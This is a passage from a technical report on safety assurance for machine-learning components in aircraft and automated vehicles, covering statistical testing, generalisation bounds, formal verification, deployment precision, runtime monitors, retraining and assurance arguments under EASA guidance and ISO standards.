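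Gottschalk and colleagues measured how strongly the errors of different neural networks correlate. They trained networks to recognise characters and everyday objects in small images, and varied the training data, the architecture and the starting weights. Even the most diverse networks had errors that correlated at about 0.60. If two networks are equally good and rarely err, this means that the second also fails on about 60 per cent of the images that the first gets wrong. Adding a second camera network with this correlation would relax the shuttle's limit only from 10⁻⁵ to about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the test would still need 180,000 encounters.

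When they trained the networks to make different errors, the average correlation fell to zero, but the individual networks got worse. Using different sensors worked better, though not well enough to match independent errors. The sensors in this experiment were simulated by viewing the same three-dimensional digit from different sides. A camera and a radar differ much more than that, so 0.60 is probably too pessimistic for the shuttle. But the team still has to look for shared causes, such as a parked van that hides the pedestrian from both. Betschinske and colleagues consider this analysis essential and say that it requires detailed knowledge of the system's internals, which a manufacturer that buys its radar from a supplier may not have.

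### Counting encounters instead of frames

A camera that films a pedestrian for five seconds at 20 frames per second delivers 100 images, and it is tempting to count them as 100 trials. If the detector misses the pedestrian in one frame, however, it will probably miss the same person in the next, which is almost identical. With m frames per encounter and a correlation ρ between their errors, the frames are worth roughly

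m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. For 100 frames and a correlation of 0.9, this comes to 1.1. A team that reported 3,000 frames without a miss would have filmed 30 pedestrians, and its result would support a miss rate below about 9 per cent instead of 0.1.

Gottschalk and colleagues count one frame for every 1 to 10 metres driven, an assumption they call ad hoc. Whole encounters can also depend on each other, for example if a team films all of them on one street on the same evening.

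*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) shows how much it matters what is counted as one unit of data. Patel and Jung trained networks to find cars in laser-scanner data from two public collections, KITTI and nuScenes. The system rejects detections whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, and the performance target limits the share of wrong detections among those it accepts. They tested whether a threshold chosen under one condition still meets the target under another. When they counted each continuous recording as one unit, neither collection was large enough to confirm that any of the target limits was met. Both collections are standard in research on automated driving, so many published results would probably be inconclusive if the data were counted this way.

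### Weak conditions behind a good average

If the shuttle team completes its 3,000 independent encounters without a miss, and the mix of encounters matches ordinary service, the overall miss rate is below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The same calculation gives much weaker results when applied to each part of the ODD separately.

| Part of the ODD | Share of encounters | Encounters in the test | Miss rate is below, with 95 per cent confidence |
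|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, sun high or behind | 90 per cent | 2,700 | 0.11 per cent |
| Night | 9 per cent | 270 | 1.1 per cent |
| Low sun ahead | 1 per cent | 30 | 9.5 per cent |

A detector that misses almost one pedestrian in ten in low sun could therefore still pass the test. Galibert and colleagues raise the same problem in MLEAP's final report, where they argue that an accuracy of 95 per cent means little until someone has examined where the other 5 per cent of results fall.

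Patel and Jung found such weak conditions by counting single frames, a method that makes the evidence look firmer than it is. Some thresholds that had met the target at short range or in clear weather missed it at long range or in rain. A common score for how well the uncertainty separates right from wrong detections did not fall in the rain, so a team that checked only this score would have missed the problem. Where a threshold did meet the target after the change, it rejected most of the correct detections, so the planning software would never have received those detections of real cars.

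One remedy is to give each class of scenario its own validation target, as *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) recommends. If the shuttle's miss rate has to stay below 0.1 per cent in each of the three parts of the ODD, with 95 per cent confidence in all three results jointly, each part needs about 4,100 encounters without a miss. Collecting the low-sun cases in ordinary service would take 41 million hours, so the team has to seek them out or stage them.

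The team could also set different limits and weight them by exposure. With 0.05 per cent in daylight, 0.3 at night and 2 in low sun, the average is at most

0.90 × 0.05 + 0.09 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 2 ≈ 0.09 per cent,

which meets the overall limit. This takes about 9,800 encounters, of which only 205 are in low sun. But the weights become inputs that someone has to justify. If low sun made up 5 per cent of encounters at the expense of daylight, the average could reach 0.17 per cent. Nor does a good average settle the matter under ISO 21448, which also requires that no known scenario leads to an unreasonable risk for specific road users. A 2 per cent miss rate for everyone who crosses in front of a low sun could well break that rule.

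### An aviation example

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a model's requirements from an aircraft safety assessment. Its example is a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a no-entry sign. A network examines 12 successive camera images, and the software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6. The safety assessment rates a missing warning as a minor failure because the pilots also watch for signs. It allows the component to miss a sign in 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations.

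Pai treats the 12 images as independent trials with the same miss probability p. The software fails to confirm the sign if the network misses it in seven or more images, which has the probability

Σ C(12, m) · pᵐ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵐ, summed from m = 7 to 12,

where C(12, m) is the number of ways to choose m images out of 12. The result stays within the safety limit as long as p is at most about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, where the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses the sign in every tenth image would thus be good enough for a function that misses one sign in 20,000.

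Pai acknowledges that successive images of the same sign are not independent, but replies that the independence assumption serves only to set the requirements, which the team must verify on real image sequences. This works only if the team verifies the limit for the complete function as well as the limit for single images. Suppose 1 per cent of signs are so faded that the network misses them in nine images out of ten, while its average miss rate over all signs is still 10 per cent. The complete function then misses almost every faded sign, or about 1 per cent of all signs. That is about 50 times the safety limit, even though the network meets the single-image requirement. Checking the safety limit directly would take about 15,000 independent approaches to a sign without a failure.

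The example covers only missed signs. Pai leaves false alarms to later work and concedes that the requirements are too optimistic without them.

Some networks output a number, such as a position, so their results don't divide clearly into hits and misses. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a thesis written with Leonardo Helicopters, proposes measuring these networks by their exceedance rate, the share of outputs whose error is larger than a set threshold. This rate captures rare large errors that an average can obscure. If a position estimate is half a metre off on most approaches but 100 metres off on one in 200, the average error is only about 1 metre. The thesis leaves converting the exceedance rate into a probability of failure per flight hour to future work.

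### Generalisation bounds

EASA also asks for generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a network may do on new data than in development. For a finished network and n independent test cases, a result called Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with probability 1 − δ that

true error ≤ test error + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

Pai uses a two-sided version, which requires 26,393 independent samples to estimate the sign detector's miss rate to within 0.012 with 99.9 per cent confidence.

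Hoeffding's inequality holds for any network and any distribution of data, but because it is so general, it requires more data than necessary when errors are rare. If the shuttle's detector misses 0.05 per cent of pedestrians in the test and the limit is 0.1 per cent, the inequality requires about 6 million encounters to confirm the limit at 95 per cent confidence. Applying the binomial distribution directly to the number of misses requires only about 10,500 encounters, including five misses.

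Bounds that start from the training error face a harder task, because they have to cover every network that training could have produced. In the simplest case, a network with W weights of b bits each is one of 2^(W·b) possible networks, and the gap between training error and true error is at most

√( (W · b · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

For a model with 1,000 8-bit weights and a million training examples, the bound is about 5 percentage points, which an engineer can use. For a model with a million 32-bit weights and 100,000 training images, it is about 1,050 percentage points, which gives no information because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent.

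More refined bounds do better, but Galibert and colleagues found the same pattern when they tried several on MLEAP's aviation tasks. For networks of moderate size, the bounds were precise enough to give confidence that the test results would hold on new data, but for deep networks they were inconclusive. The project's review of earlier research also found that some measures based on the size of the weights give better scores to networks that generalise worse. Galibert and colleagues recommend supplementing the bounds with statistical tests, simulations and an analysis of the errors.

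All these bounds hold only if new data come from the same source as the data used to calculate them. A bound calculated from German recordings gives no guarantee for a shuttle in Norway, however many images the recordings contain.

### Robustness tests and formal proofs

In a robustness test, engineers deliberately change the inputs, for instance by adding noise, blur or artificial fog, and measure how much the errors increase. The result holds for the changes they tried. If they drew those changes at random from a stated range, they can also estimate the error rate over the whole range, but they will probably miss a rare and especially harmful change. Galibert and colleagues warn that the ISO/IEC standards on AI tend to use "robustness" for what EASA separates into stability and robustness, so a supplier's robustness report may cover only one of the two properties EASA asks for.

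Formal verification replaces sampling with a proof that covers every input in a range. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) gives a simple form of the property to be proved, in which the output stays between a lower and an upper limit for all inputs within 5 per cent of a given one. One way to prove it is to calculate with intervals instead of single numbers. If a unit in the network computes 2a − b, with a between 0.9 and 1.1 and b between 0.4 and 0.6, its result lies between 1.2 and 1.8. The program passes this interval to the next layer and continues layer by layer until it reaches the output.

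This method, a form of abstract interpretation, never misses a violation, but it can fail to prove a property that is true. If a later unit subtracts *a* from itself, the answer is always 0, but the interval calculation gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. This excess width can build up over many layers until the final interval is too wide to be useful. Exact solvers avoid this by handling the on and off cases of each unit separately. With 50 undecided units, there are up to 2⁵⁰ combinations (about a million billion), although good solvers can rule out most of them early.

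A proof of stability does not show that the answer is right. If the network misses the runway in the original image, the proof shows only that it misses the runway in every similar image too. The proof also does not cover a different airport, or fog that changes the pixels by more than the stated range.

Most properties that engineers can prove today are local in this sense, though Galibert and colleagues mention exceptions for networks with few inputs. If a network has five inputs, as some collision-avoidance networks do, a team can divide each input's range into ten parts and check all 100,000 boxes in about 28 hours, at one second per box. For a camera image with a million pixels, even splitting each pixel's range in two would give 2^1,000,000 boxes.

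MLEAP recommends combining methods. Galibert and colleagues consider statistical tests suitable for stability, bias, variance and the search for corner cases. They prefer formal methods for showing which states a system can reach over time, where sampling cannot give a strong enough guarantee. They would consider relying on field trials and benchmarks, which depend more on human judgement, only for less critical uses.

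EASA and Collins Aerospace tried formal methods on a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance on the ground. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* reports that the study, finished in April 2023, produced concrete evidence on stability, robustness and intended behaviour. One intended behaviour is monotonicity, which means that the estimated life should not go up if the signs of wear increase and everything else stays the same. Cofer (2023), presenting the study for Collins, compares robustness near the edge of the ODD with the tests for abnormal inputs that DO-178C already requires of ordinary software. An engineer can write such properties down without knowing the right answer for every bearing, which makes them unusually close to conventional requirements.

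Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) cite the study as an example of formal methods used as a means of compliance, the role that EASA's guidance foresees for them. However, EASA concluded that the tools needed further development before they could handle networks with many inputs. MLEAP's later experiments confirmed and extended the study's findings but did not remove this limit. A runway detector that works on camera images has far more inputs than the bearing estimator.

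Collins has since applied formal methods to generalisation. Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* presents a mathematically guaranteed bound on the error for unseen inputs, rather than one that holds at a given confidence level. To prove such a bound over a whole region of inputs, engineers need a way to determine the right answer everywhere in it. The original calculation could supply those answers for the company's cruising-altitude network, but a runway detector has them only for images that somebody has labelled.

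## Evidence from the deployed system

Developers measure a network's error rates and calculate its bounds on the computers where they trained it. The aircraft runs a converted copy on a different processor, and the copy can produce different outputs. Engineers therefore have to show that the copy behaves like the original. They also have to prepare for errors that both share and keep checking the component while it is in service.

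### Why the installed network gives different answers

A processor stores numbers with limited precision and rounds after nearly every operation, so the order of operations affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice, so the total stays at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds that to 101. One layer of a network can add thousands of products, and the order depends partly on the compiler, the program that translates the network for a particular processor.

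Developers may also change the number format. They usually train with 32-bit floating-point numbers, but some onboard chips use 8-bit integers, which run from −128 to 127. That format cannot represent the sum of 127 and 1, so one processor may return −128 while another returns 127. ONNX, a file format for moving networks between tools, does not define the result, as Valot, Fabre and colleagues point out in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025).

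An identical copy would avoid these problems, but to make one, engineers would have to reproduce every rounding step of one version of the training software, which changes regularly. Valot and colleagues at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA propose a looser standard called semantics preservation, which the installed network satisfies if it meets every performance limit that the trained network met.

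To check this, engineers calculate a margin for each limit, which is how far the two networks' outputs may differ without breaking it. The calculation is simplest for a limit on the largest error, because

largest error of installed network ≤ largest error of trained network + largest difference between the two.

One of the paper's test networks estimates a helicopter's weight. Its largest error was 0.55 and the limit was 1.0, so the installed version could differ by up to about 0.45. The tightest margin came from R², the share of variation in the true values that a model explains. The network scored 0.841 against a minimum of 0.83, which gave a margin of 0.008. For a second network, which estimates loads on the aircraft, the tightest margin was 0.015.

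The table shows the largest differences across 4,288 test cases for weight and 2,000 for loads. The 32-bit versions ran on an embedded processor, and the others on a server.

| Number format | Weight: largest difference | Within 0.008? | Loads: largest difference | Within 0.015? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 0.0000007 | Yes | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Yes | 0.002 | Yes |
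| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes | 0.002 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Yes | 0.01 | No |
| bfloat16, a shortened 32-bit format | 0.02 | No | 0.01 | No |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No | 0.03 | No |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | No | 0.1 | No |

Valot and colleagues gave these verdicts. They count two formats as failures for loads even though the printed difference of 0.01 is below the margin, perhaps because they truncated the difference when printing it.

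The margin of 0.008 is probably too large. The formula behind it uses the trained network's average signed error, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel. Suppose the network is 0.05 too high in one case and 0.05 too low in another, and the installed version makes each error 0.008 larger. The mean squared error rises by about 0.00086, but the formula allows for a rise of only 0.00006. Using the average size of the errors instead gives a margin of about 0.003, roughly the difference that the 16-bit floating-point version produced. The 32-bit version on the embedded processor is well within both margins.

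With this method, the engineers who install the network can also test it without labelled data, because they only have to compare its outputs with those of the trained network. They could therefore use millions of inputs, which would help because a few thousand test cases cannot prove that the difference between the outputs never exceeds the margin. Valot and colleagues leave such a proof to future work.

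### From the model description to code and chips

In the draft standard ED-324, a written description of the trained network comes between training and implementation. The description records every operation and how the operations connect, and Valot and colleagues would add the margins. Under DO-178C, the performance limits can become high-level requirements, and engineers can generate source code from the description and trace it in the usual way. However, none of the code generators that the team considered supported the main type of layer in the weight estimator, so the engineers rebuilt the network by hand in Scade, a modelling tool for safety-critical software.

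Large vision networks may need an accelerator, a chip that does many multiplications at once. EASA considers its hardware guidance, which builds on DO-254, sufficient for single-purpose chips and for FPGAs, which have configurable circuits. It expects to need new guidance for graphics processors, because their internal parts can interfere with each other in very complex ways.

Even with an FPGA, the compiler can transform a network so many times that it becomes difficult to trace. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, by Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues (2025), addresses this problem in TVM, the accelerator's original compiler. The replacement compiler pads each matrix to a size that the chip can handle, splits it into blocks and writes the blocks to binary files. It also produces intermediate results that a reviewer can inspect.

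This accelerator takes 8-bit inputs, adds the products in 32 bits and truncates the results to 8 bits. If truncation keeps only the lowest eight bits, a sum of 300 becomes 44. Developers therefore have to scale the network so that its sums fit, and compare the scaled network with the trained version. Faure-Gignoux and colleagues used simulators to run their compiler's output for LeNet-5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits. This shows that a more traceable compiler can work, but the simulations do not cover timing or errors on a real chip in an aircraft.

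### Runtime monitors

A deployed model that exactly reproduces the trained model also reproduces its mistakes. A runtime monitor can catch some of them in service by checking whether inputs or outputs stay within stated limits. EASA asks applicants to monitor the component's inputs against its operational design domain (ODD), its outputs against performance limits, and its confidence in those outputs against a set level. The table shows how three kinds of check could work for the runway detector.

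| Check | What goes in | What happens on an alarm | Missed alarm | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD parameters | Distance, brightness and visibility, where possible from other sensors | The display removes the runway marking and shows that the function is unavailable | The aircraft is outside the ODD and the marking stays | The aircraft is inside the ODD and the marking disappears |
| Input similarity | The camera image, compared with the training images | The display does the same, and a recorder keeps the image for the developers | An unfamiliar image passes | The monitor rejects a familiar image |
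| Output plausibility | The marked outline, the aircraft's position and the surveyed position of the runway | The system discards the outline, and withdraws the function if the alarm persists | A wrong outline passes | The monitor rejects a correct outline |

Checking a few sensor readings against limits is easy, but nobody can write such limits for a whole image. EASA suggests a separate program that recognises unfamiliar images. The affinity that autoSAFE computes could identify unfamiliar inputs that have few parameters. EASA also wants the monitor to check the distribution of inputs, not just their range. The monitor can detect that an image is too dark from that image alone, but it needs a long series to detect that dusk landings have become twice as common. The distribution check therefore suits recorded data better than a warning in flight.

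Plausibility checks can be simple conventional code. With the camera from the earlier examples, a runway 45 metres wide and 2 km away appears 45 pixels wide, so an outline 20 pixels wide must be wrong. But checking only the width would accept an outline around a parallel taxiway of similar width.

Engineers test a monitor by running it on labelled recordings and counting its mistakes. Suppose the detector is wrong in 100 of 10,000 approaches. The monitor flags 80 of these, but also flags 495 (5 per cent) of the 9,900 approaches in which the detector is right. The rate of unflagged errors falls from 1 to 0.2 per cent. However, only 80 of the 575 alarms, about one in seven, indicate a real error, and pilots lose the function in almost 6 per cent of approaches.

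These figures depend on what the monitor is supposed to find. A monitor that recognises every snow-covered runway still misses all the errors the detector makes in clear weather, so engineers should count missed exits from the ODD and missed detector errors separately.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. Pilots can easily do without a cross-check on one approach. A driverless shuttle has to slow down or stop, and if it does so without reason, the car behind may hit it.

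### Safety nets

EASA uses the term "safety net" for the conventional backup system that takes over when a monitor finds the learned component's output outside its limits. A conventional function can also limit the output all the time. For example, a learned planner might set a shuttle's speed while ordinary software caps it according to the clear distance ahead, as measured by a laser scanner. With the braking and delay from the earlier examples, a clear distance of 10 metres allows at most 34 km/h, whatever the planner's output. This limit is safe only if the scanner detects everything the shuttle could hit.

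The DLR study *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* uses "safety net" to mean a network combined with a table of corrections. The researchers start with a complete table of the right advice for a simplified collision-avoidance system and train networks to reproduce it. They then run the networks on every entry and store the right advice for each one a network gets wrong. In flight, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest entry and uses the stored correction if there is one, or the network's answer if not.

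| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Share that the networks get right | 99.65 per cent | 97.77 per cent |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The answers then match the original table at every entry, however poor the networks are. A worse network only needs more corrections. There is therefore no need to test how well the networks generalise, and the researchers deliberately train and test on the same data.

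The memory savings are less convincing. The researchers compare their results with the 4 GiB that the real system, ACAS X, would need, but their simplified tables are far smaller. A plain list with one byte of advice per entry would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one. This is less space than the safety net takes, and the list would give the same answers without any network. Compression could save memory for the full ACAS X, for which they estimate up to 1.2 billion states per network, but they have not built a safety net of that size.

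The guarantee also covers only the table entries. The horizontal table has 41 bearings for the other aircraft, or one every 9 degrees if evenly spaced. Rounding can therefore shift the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees, which changes the assumed position of an aircraft 10,000 feet away by about 785 feet. The original system interpolates between entries instead of rounding. An earlier safety net did cover the space between entries by proving agreement over whole regions, but only for constant speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach.

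A runway detector cannot have such a safety net because nobody can list every possible image with its right answer. Even a complete table may contain bad advice. The networks would then learn it, and comparing them with the table would reveal no error to correct.

### Whether a monitor can lower the assurance level

Under ARP4754, if a hazardous failure requires two independent items to fail, one can be at development assurance level (DAL) B and the other as low as DAL D. A developer might therefore want to build the monitor at DAL B and the network at DAL D.

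EASA does not accept such reductions inside a learned component, but it lets applicants assign different levels to separate learned components in the same system. Britain's Military Aviation Authority is more open to the idea. According to its *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), conventional safety monitors can limit the behaviour of the whole system and so reduce the criticality of the AI, but the Authority does not specify how large the reduction may be. For faults in cars, ISO 26262 allows similar splits between independent parts. ISO 21448 has no levels to lower, so under that standard a monitor helps only by reducing the remaining risk.

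The main argument against a lower level is that a monitor and a network, like the shuttle's camera and radar, can fail for the same reason. Suppose the detector is wrong in 1 of 1,000 approaches and the monitor misses 1 in 100 errors. If the failures are independent, an unflagged error occurs once in 100,000 approaches. Now suppose water on the lens causes a tenth of the detector's errors, and a monitor that uses the same camera misses all of these. The rate becomes

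0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00011,

or about one in 9,000, which is 11 times higher.

Writing the monitor in conventional code does not remove this problem, because the water affects the image before any software runs. A similarity monitor can also share the network's training data. If that data includes mislabelled taxiways, the network learns to mark taxiways and the monitor treats those images as familiar. A plausibility check based on satellite navigation and a runway survey shares fewer causes of failure with the camera, so it deserves more credit.

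EASA asks applicants to check that supposedly independent items have uncorrelated errors. Engineers can check a monitor by measuring how often it fails to raise an alarm on inputs that the detector gets wrong. The rate of missed alarms on randomly chosen images would be low even if the errors were correlated, because the detector gets nearly all of those images right.

### What operating records add

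EASA expects the applicant, before approval, to decide which data to record in service and to set metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods. The records have to show whether the design assumptions still hold. Operating conditions can depart from those assumptions, for example when an airline starts flying to airports with different runway lights.

Suppose the designers assumed low sun on 1 per cent of approaches. A fleet that makes 2,000 approaches a month should then record about 20 of them. If a monthly count above 30 triggers an alarm, chance alone would cause one about once every six years. If low sun became twice as common, the count would exceed 30 in more than nine months out of ten. Alarms this frequent would show that the conditions had changed, but the developers would still have to find out whether the detector's errors had increased.

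Errors are harder to count because records from service come without labels. For the runway detector, engineers can later compare its outlines with the surveyed position of the runway. A missed pedestrian may leave no trace if nobody gets hurt. A manufacturer could save recordings whenever the driver brakes hard and the system does not, but this would miss cases where the pedestrian steps back in time. If the car saves data only when a monitor raises an alarm, the records will omit the errors that the monitor missed. The manufacturer therefore also needs a random sample of ordinary driving.

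EASA distinguishes three uses of recorded data. The airline uses it to manage the safety of its own operations, and the manufacturer uses it to check the component's performance across the fleet. Accident investigators need enough data to reconstruct the system's inputs and outputs and the crew's response, so EASA wants a crashworthy memory on board. The recorded data should also include monitor results.

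EASA's assessment builds on aircraft manufacturers' existing duties to collect reports of failures and tell the authority about potentially unsafe conditions. If EASA confirms an unsafe condition, it can issue an airworthiness directive, which makes the correction mandatory.

ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 also call for monitoring in the field, but they let the manufacturer decide how to respond. The manufacturer treats a newly found hazard as another triggering condition and evaluates it like the others. The power to force a recall has to come from vehicle law, since neither document provides it. Airlines run organised programmes to record data from their large aircraft, while a car manufacturer may receive little data from privately owned cars, depending on the cars' data connections and on privacy rules.

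### Retraining and frozen models

If the records show a weakness, the obvious response is to add images and retrain. Retraining can change any of the weights, so it counts as a design change. EASA specifies which evidence an applicant must renew after each of four kinds of change.

| Change | Main work to repeat | What the applicant can mostly reuse |
|---|---|---|
| New place of use, such as another airport | Limits of the ODD, data, training and tests | Data quality requirements, network architecture |
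| New task, such as detecting drones as well as aircraft | Nearly everything | Very little |
| New version of the training software | Training, tests and implementation | ODD and data sets |
| New onboard computer | Implementation and its tests | ODD, data and training results |

In all four cases, the applicant also repeats the final review of data, training and implementation. None of the cases quite covers adding images for the same task and ODD. Adding them would probably require new work on data, training, tests and implementation, since all of these depend on the images or the weights. For cars, UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to assess whether a software update affects the type approval, and a new set of weights would be a software update.

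Early guidance favours models that stay fixed after training because the evidence applies to one set of weights. If a fleet completes 300,000 approaches without a dangerous error, that record does not apply to a retrained network. The manufacturer can run the old recordings through the new network, but only if the aircraft stored the images.

If a network kept learning in service, every change would make the evidence out of date. Aircraft in the same fleet could soon carry different networks, and an error found in one might not exist in the others. The Military Aviation Authority therefore recommends that early projects use fixed models within a defined ODD. It warns that adaptive systems with safety-related functions would be significantly harder to certify. It also wants continued monitoring for evidence against the system's safety.

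The disadvantage of freezing a detector is that it cannot adapt when an airport changes its lights. Aircraft keep flying with a known weakness until the authority approves a retrained version. Until then, the manufacturer can narrow the operational design domain (ODD), for example by excluding the affected airports in the flight manual, but pilots must then fly there without the detector.

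## How the evidence is assembled and judged

An applicant with a frozen runway detector may give the authority a domain definition, data records, test reports, a monitor design and a plan for recording flights. None of these documents shows by itself that the detector is safe enough. An assurance argument is a structured chain of reasoning from this evidence to a safety claim, so a reviewer who disagrees can point to the step that fails.

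### The parts of an argument

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote argument templates for autonomous systems for Dstl, Britain's defence research laboratory. The arguments consist of claims, evidence and the reasoning that links the two. Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing such arguments, also has separate symbols for context, strategy and assumptions. The table shows these parts with illustrative values for the runway detector.

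| Part | Purpose | Runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States something that is either true or false | The detector misses at most 1 per cent of visible runways in its operational design domain (ODD) |
| Context | Fixes what the claim means | Daylight, visibility above 5 km, no snow on the runway |
| Strategy | Explains how the evidence would establish the claim | Estimate the miss rate from approaches like those in service |
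| Evidence | Supports the claim with a result | 35 misses in 5,000 independent approaches |
| Assumption | Fills a gap without support | The test airports are typical of those in service |
| Defeater | Gives a reason to doubt a step | All the test flights took place between May and September |

The test result is good enough for the conditions tested. The detector missed 0.7 per cent of the runways, and the true miss rate under those conditions is below about 0.93 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The defeater shows that the test provides little evidence about November, when the sun is lower and runways are wet more often. Bloomfield and colleagues call this an undercutting defeater, because it weakens the support for the claim without showing that the detector performs worse. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as an airline's records of a 3 per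 cent miss rate.

The applicant could deal with the summer flights by flying in winter, but to deal with the airline's records, it would have to find an error in them, improve the detector or weaken the claim. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest writing a counter-case, an argument that the claim is false, to find doubts that the original team missed.

### Why an input needs its own support

Most documented assurance inputs enter an argument as context or assumptions. Errors in them are hard to see because a test can contradict a claim but not the context the team assumed when designing the test. Suppose a team assumes that pilots won't use a detector in snow and tests it 5,000 times in other conditions. If pilots then use it in snow, the test results are still correct but don't apply.

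Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, use the assurance claim points that also appear in ISO's draft. At each point, the team gives reasons to believe the assertion, identifies the remaining doubts, and shows that these doubts are too small to matter.

One input, for example, might be that the camera points 3 degrees below the aircraft's axis. A measurement on the finished aircraft supports this better than the installation drawing does. The mount may still bend by 0.1 degrees in flight, which would shift the apparent position of a runway 3 km away by about 5 metres. This remaining doubt is acceptable if the cross-check tolerates an error of 20 metres.

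No measurement can confirm the 1 per cent target, so the safety assessors have to support it differently, by explaining what pilots do when the detector misses a runway and why they can cope with one miss in 100. Without that explanation, the target is just an assumption. The support will rest on further inputs, such as the calibration of the instrument that measured the camera angle. This chain of support has to end somewhere, and a reasonable place is a statement that the reviewer can check directly.

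### Listed objectives and safety cases

Aviation engineers usually show compliance by meeting a list of objectives. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, evidence under DO-178C must support the specific objective the applicant cites it for, pass review by someone who did not produce it, and agree with the project's other records. A test report that fails any of these requirements is not adequate evidence.

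ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous products, instead centre on an argument that the developer builds. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) gives UL 4600's two conditions for a valid argument: evidence supports every claim, and factual, objective data support the evidence. The data from the 5,000 summer approaches are factual and objective, but they only weakly support a claim about the whole year.

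The best reason for a list is that the applicant does not choose what goes on it. A team whose network gives very different results each time it is trained would prefer not to discuss this, but EASA's objective on the stability of learning requires it to. A list also lets assessors compare applicants, because they answer the same questions. A team that writes its own argument can choose favourable evidence without meaning to mislead anyone, and a reviewer may notice a gap in a list more easily than a subject missing from a persuasive argument.

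A list of required activities works only if the people who write it already know which activities make a technology safe, and nobody has that experience with learned components. For example, a network that had only memorised its training images could meet EASA's objective LM-08. If the applicant had to argue that the network was safe instead, they would have to explain why good results on training images show that it works on new ones, and the gap in the reasoning would be obvious.

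Bloomfield and colleagues see a trend towards outcome-based cases wherever the technology is new, including in research for NASA and the FAA. For learned components, it is probably sensible to use both a list as the minimum and an argument for why that list is enough for the particular component. ISO/PAS 8800 already partly does this, since it also specifies requirements and work products.

### BSI's stop-sign detector

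In January 2025, BSI, the British standards body, published a worked example of ISO/PAS 8800, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025). It uses the same stop-sign detector and figures as Paterson and colleagues used for AMLAS, and adds links to ISO's requirements and work products. It builds the assurance argument in five fragments, one after each stage of the work. The last column of the table lists what a reviewer would still have to accept.

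| Fragment | Main work products | What the reviewer still has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Allocated requirements | Definition of the input space; limits on missed, false and misplaced signs | The rest of the car can cope with the errors these limits permit |
| 2. Refined requirements | Minimum score of 0.90 across listed weather, light and sign conditions | A detector with this score meets all three limits |
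| 3. Data | Data requirements, three data sets, results of checking them | German images from a different camera are close enough |
| 4. Model | Trained model, development log, internal test results | Weights from an autonomous truck are a suitable starting point |
| 5. Verification | Results on data made by people outside the development team | Simulated haze affects the detector as real fog does |

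The first fragment limits false signs but relies on the rest of the car to handle those it allows. At 20 frames per second, a detector that reports a false stop sign in 1 per cent of frames does so every five seconds on average. The car is safe only if its decision software waits for several detections before braking and false detections rarely persist over several frames. The original wording is also ambiguous. The detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame" where there is none. Hawkins presumably means that the detector must report no sign in more than 99 per cent of such frames, but a supplier could read the sentence as permitting false signs in 98 per cent of them.

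One data requirement is to have equal numbers of every sign in the British regulations, but the images come from German roads and cannot include signs that exist only in Britain. The team merges rare wildlife warnings into one class, which balances the remaining classes but does not meet the requirement as written.

Another requirement calls for images of every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. The listed levels give

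4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations.

The team has about 52,000 images in 43 classes, or about 1,200 per class if it divides them equally. That is too few for one stop sign in each combination of conditions, even before the team sets aside a fifth of the images for internal tests. Some combinations are impossible, and synthetic images can fill others. But Hawkins reports a shortage only of heavy-rain images, and counting the images for each condition separately would not reveal a missing combination.

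In the last fragment, the evidence does not match the claim. Hawkins wants to show that the detector is at least as good as a competent human driver at spotting stop signs in fog. The evidence is a score that stays at 0.90 or above up to a simulated haze level of 0.5. The example includes no measurement of human drivers and does not specify which haze level corresponds to the "high" fog in the requirements. An assessor should treat both gaps as undercutting defeaters, because the detector may be better than a person in fog but the test cannot show it.

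Hawkins states that the example covers a single iteration and not every requirement of ISO/PAS 8800. The example leaves hardware failures and faults in the computer that runs the network to other work. It lists a validation report for the integrated system among the work products, but works through only the component's tests. It has no chapter on operation after release or on confidence in the development tools. The example therefore shows well how an argument fits together, but is a poor guide to how much evidence is enough.

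### How a reviewer weighs confidence

Burton and Herd start with the condition that a learned component has to satisfy:

P( output meets the guarantees | input meets the assumptions ) ≥ required success rate.

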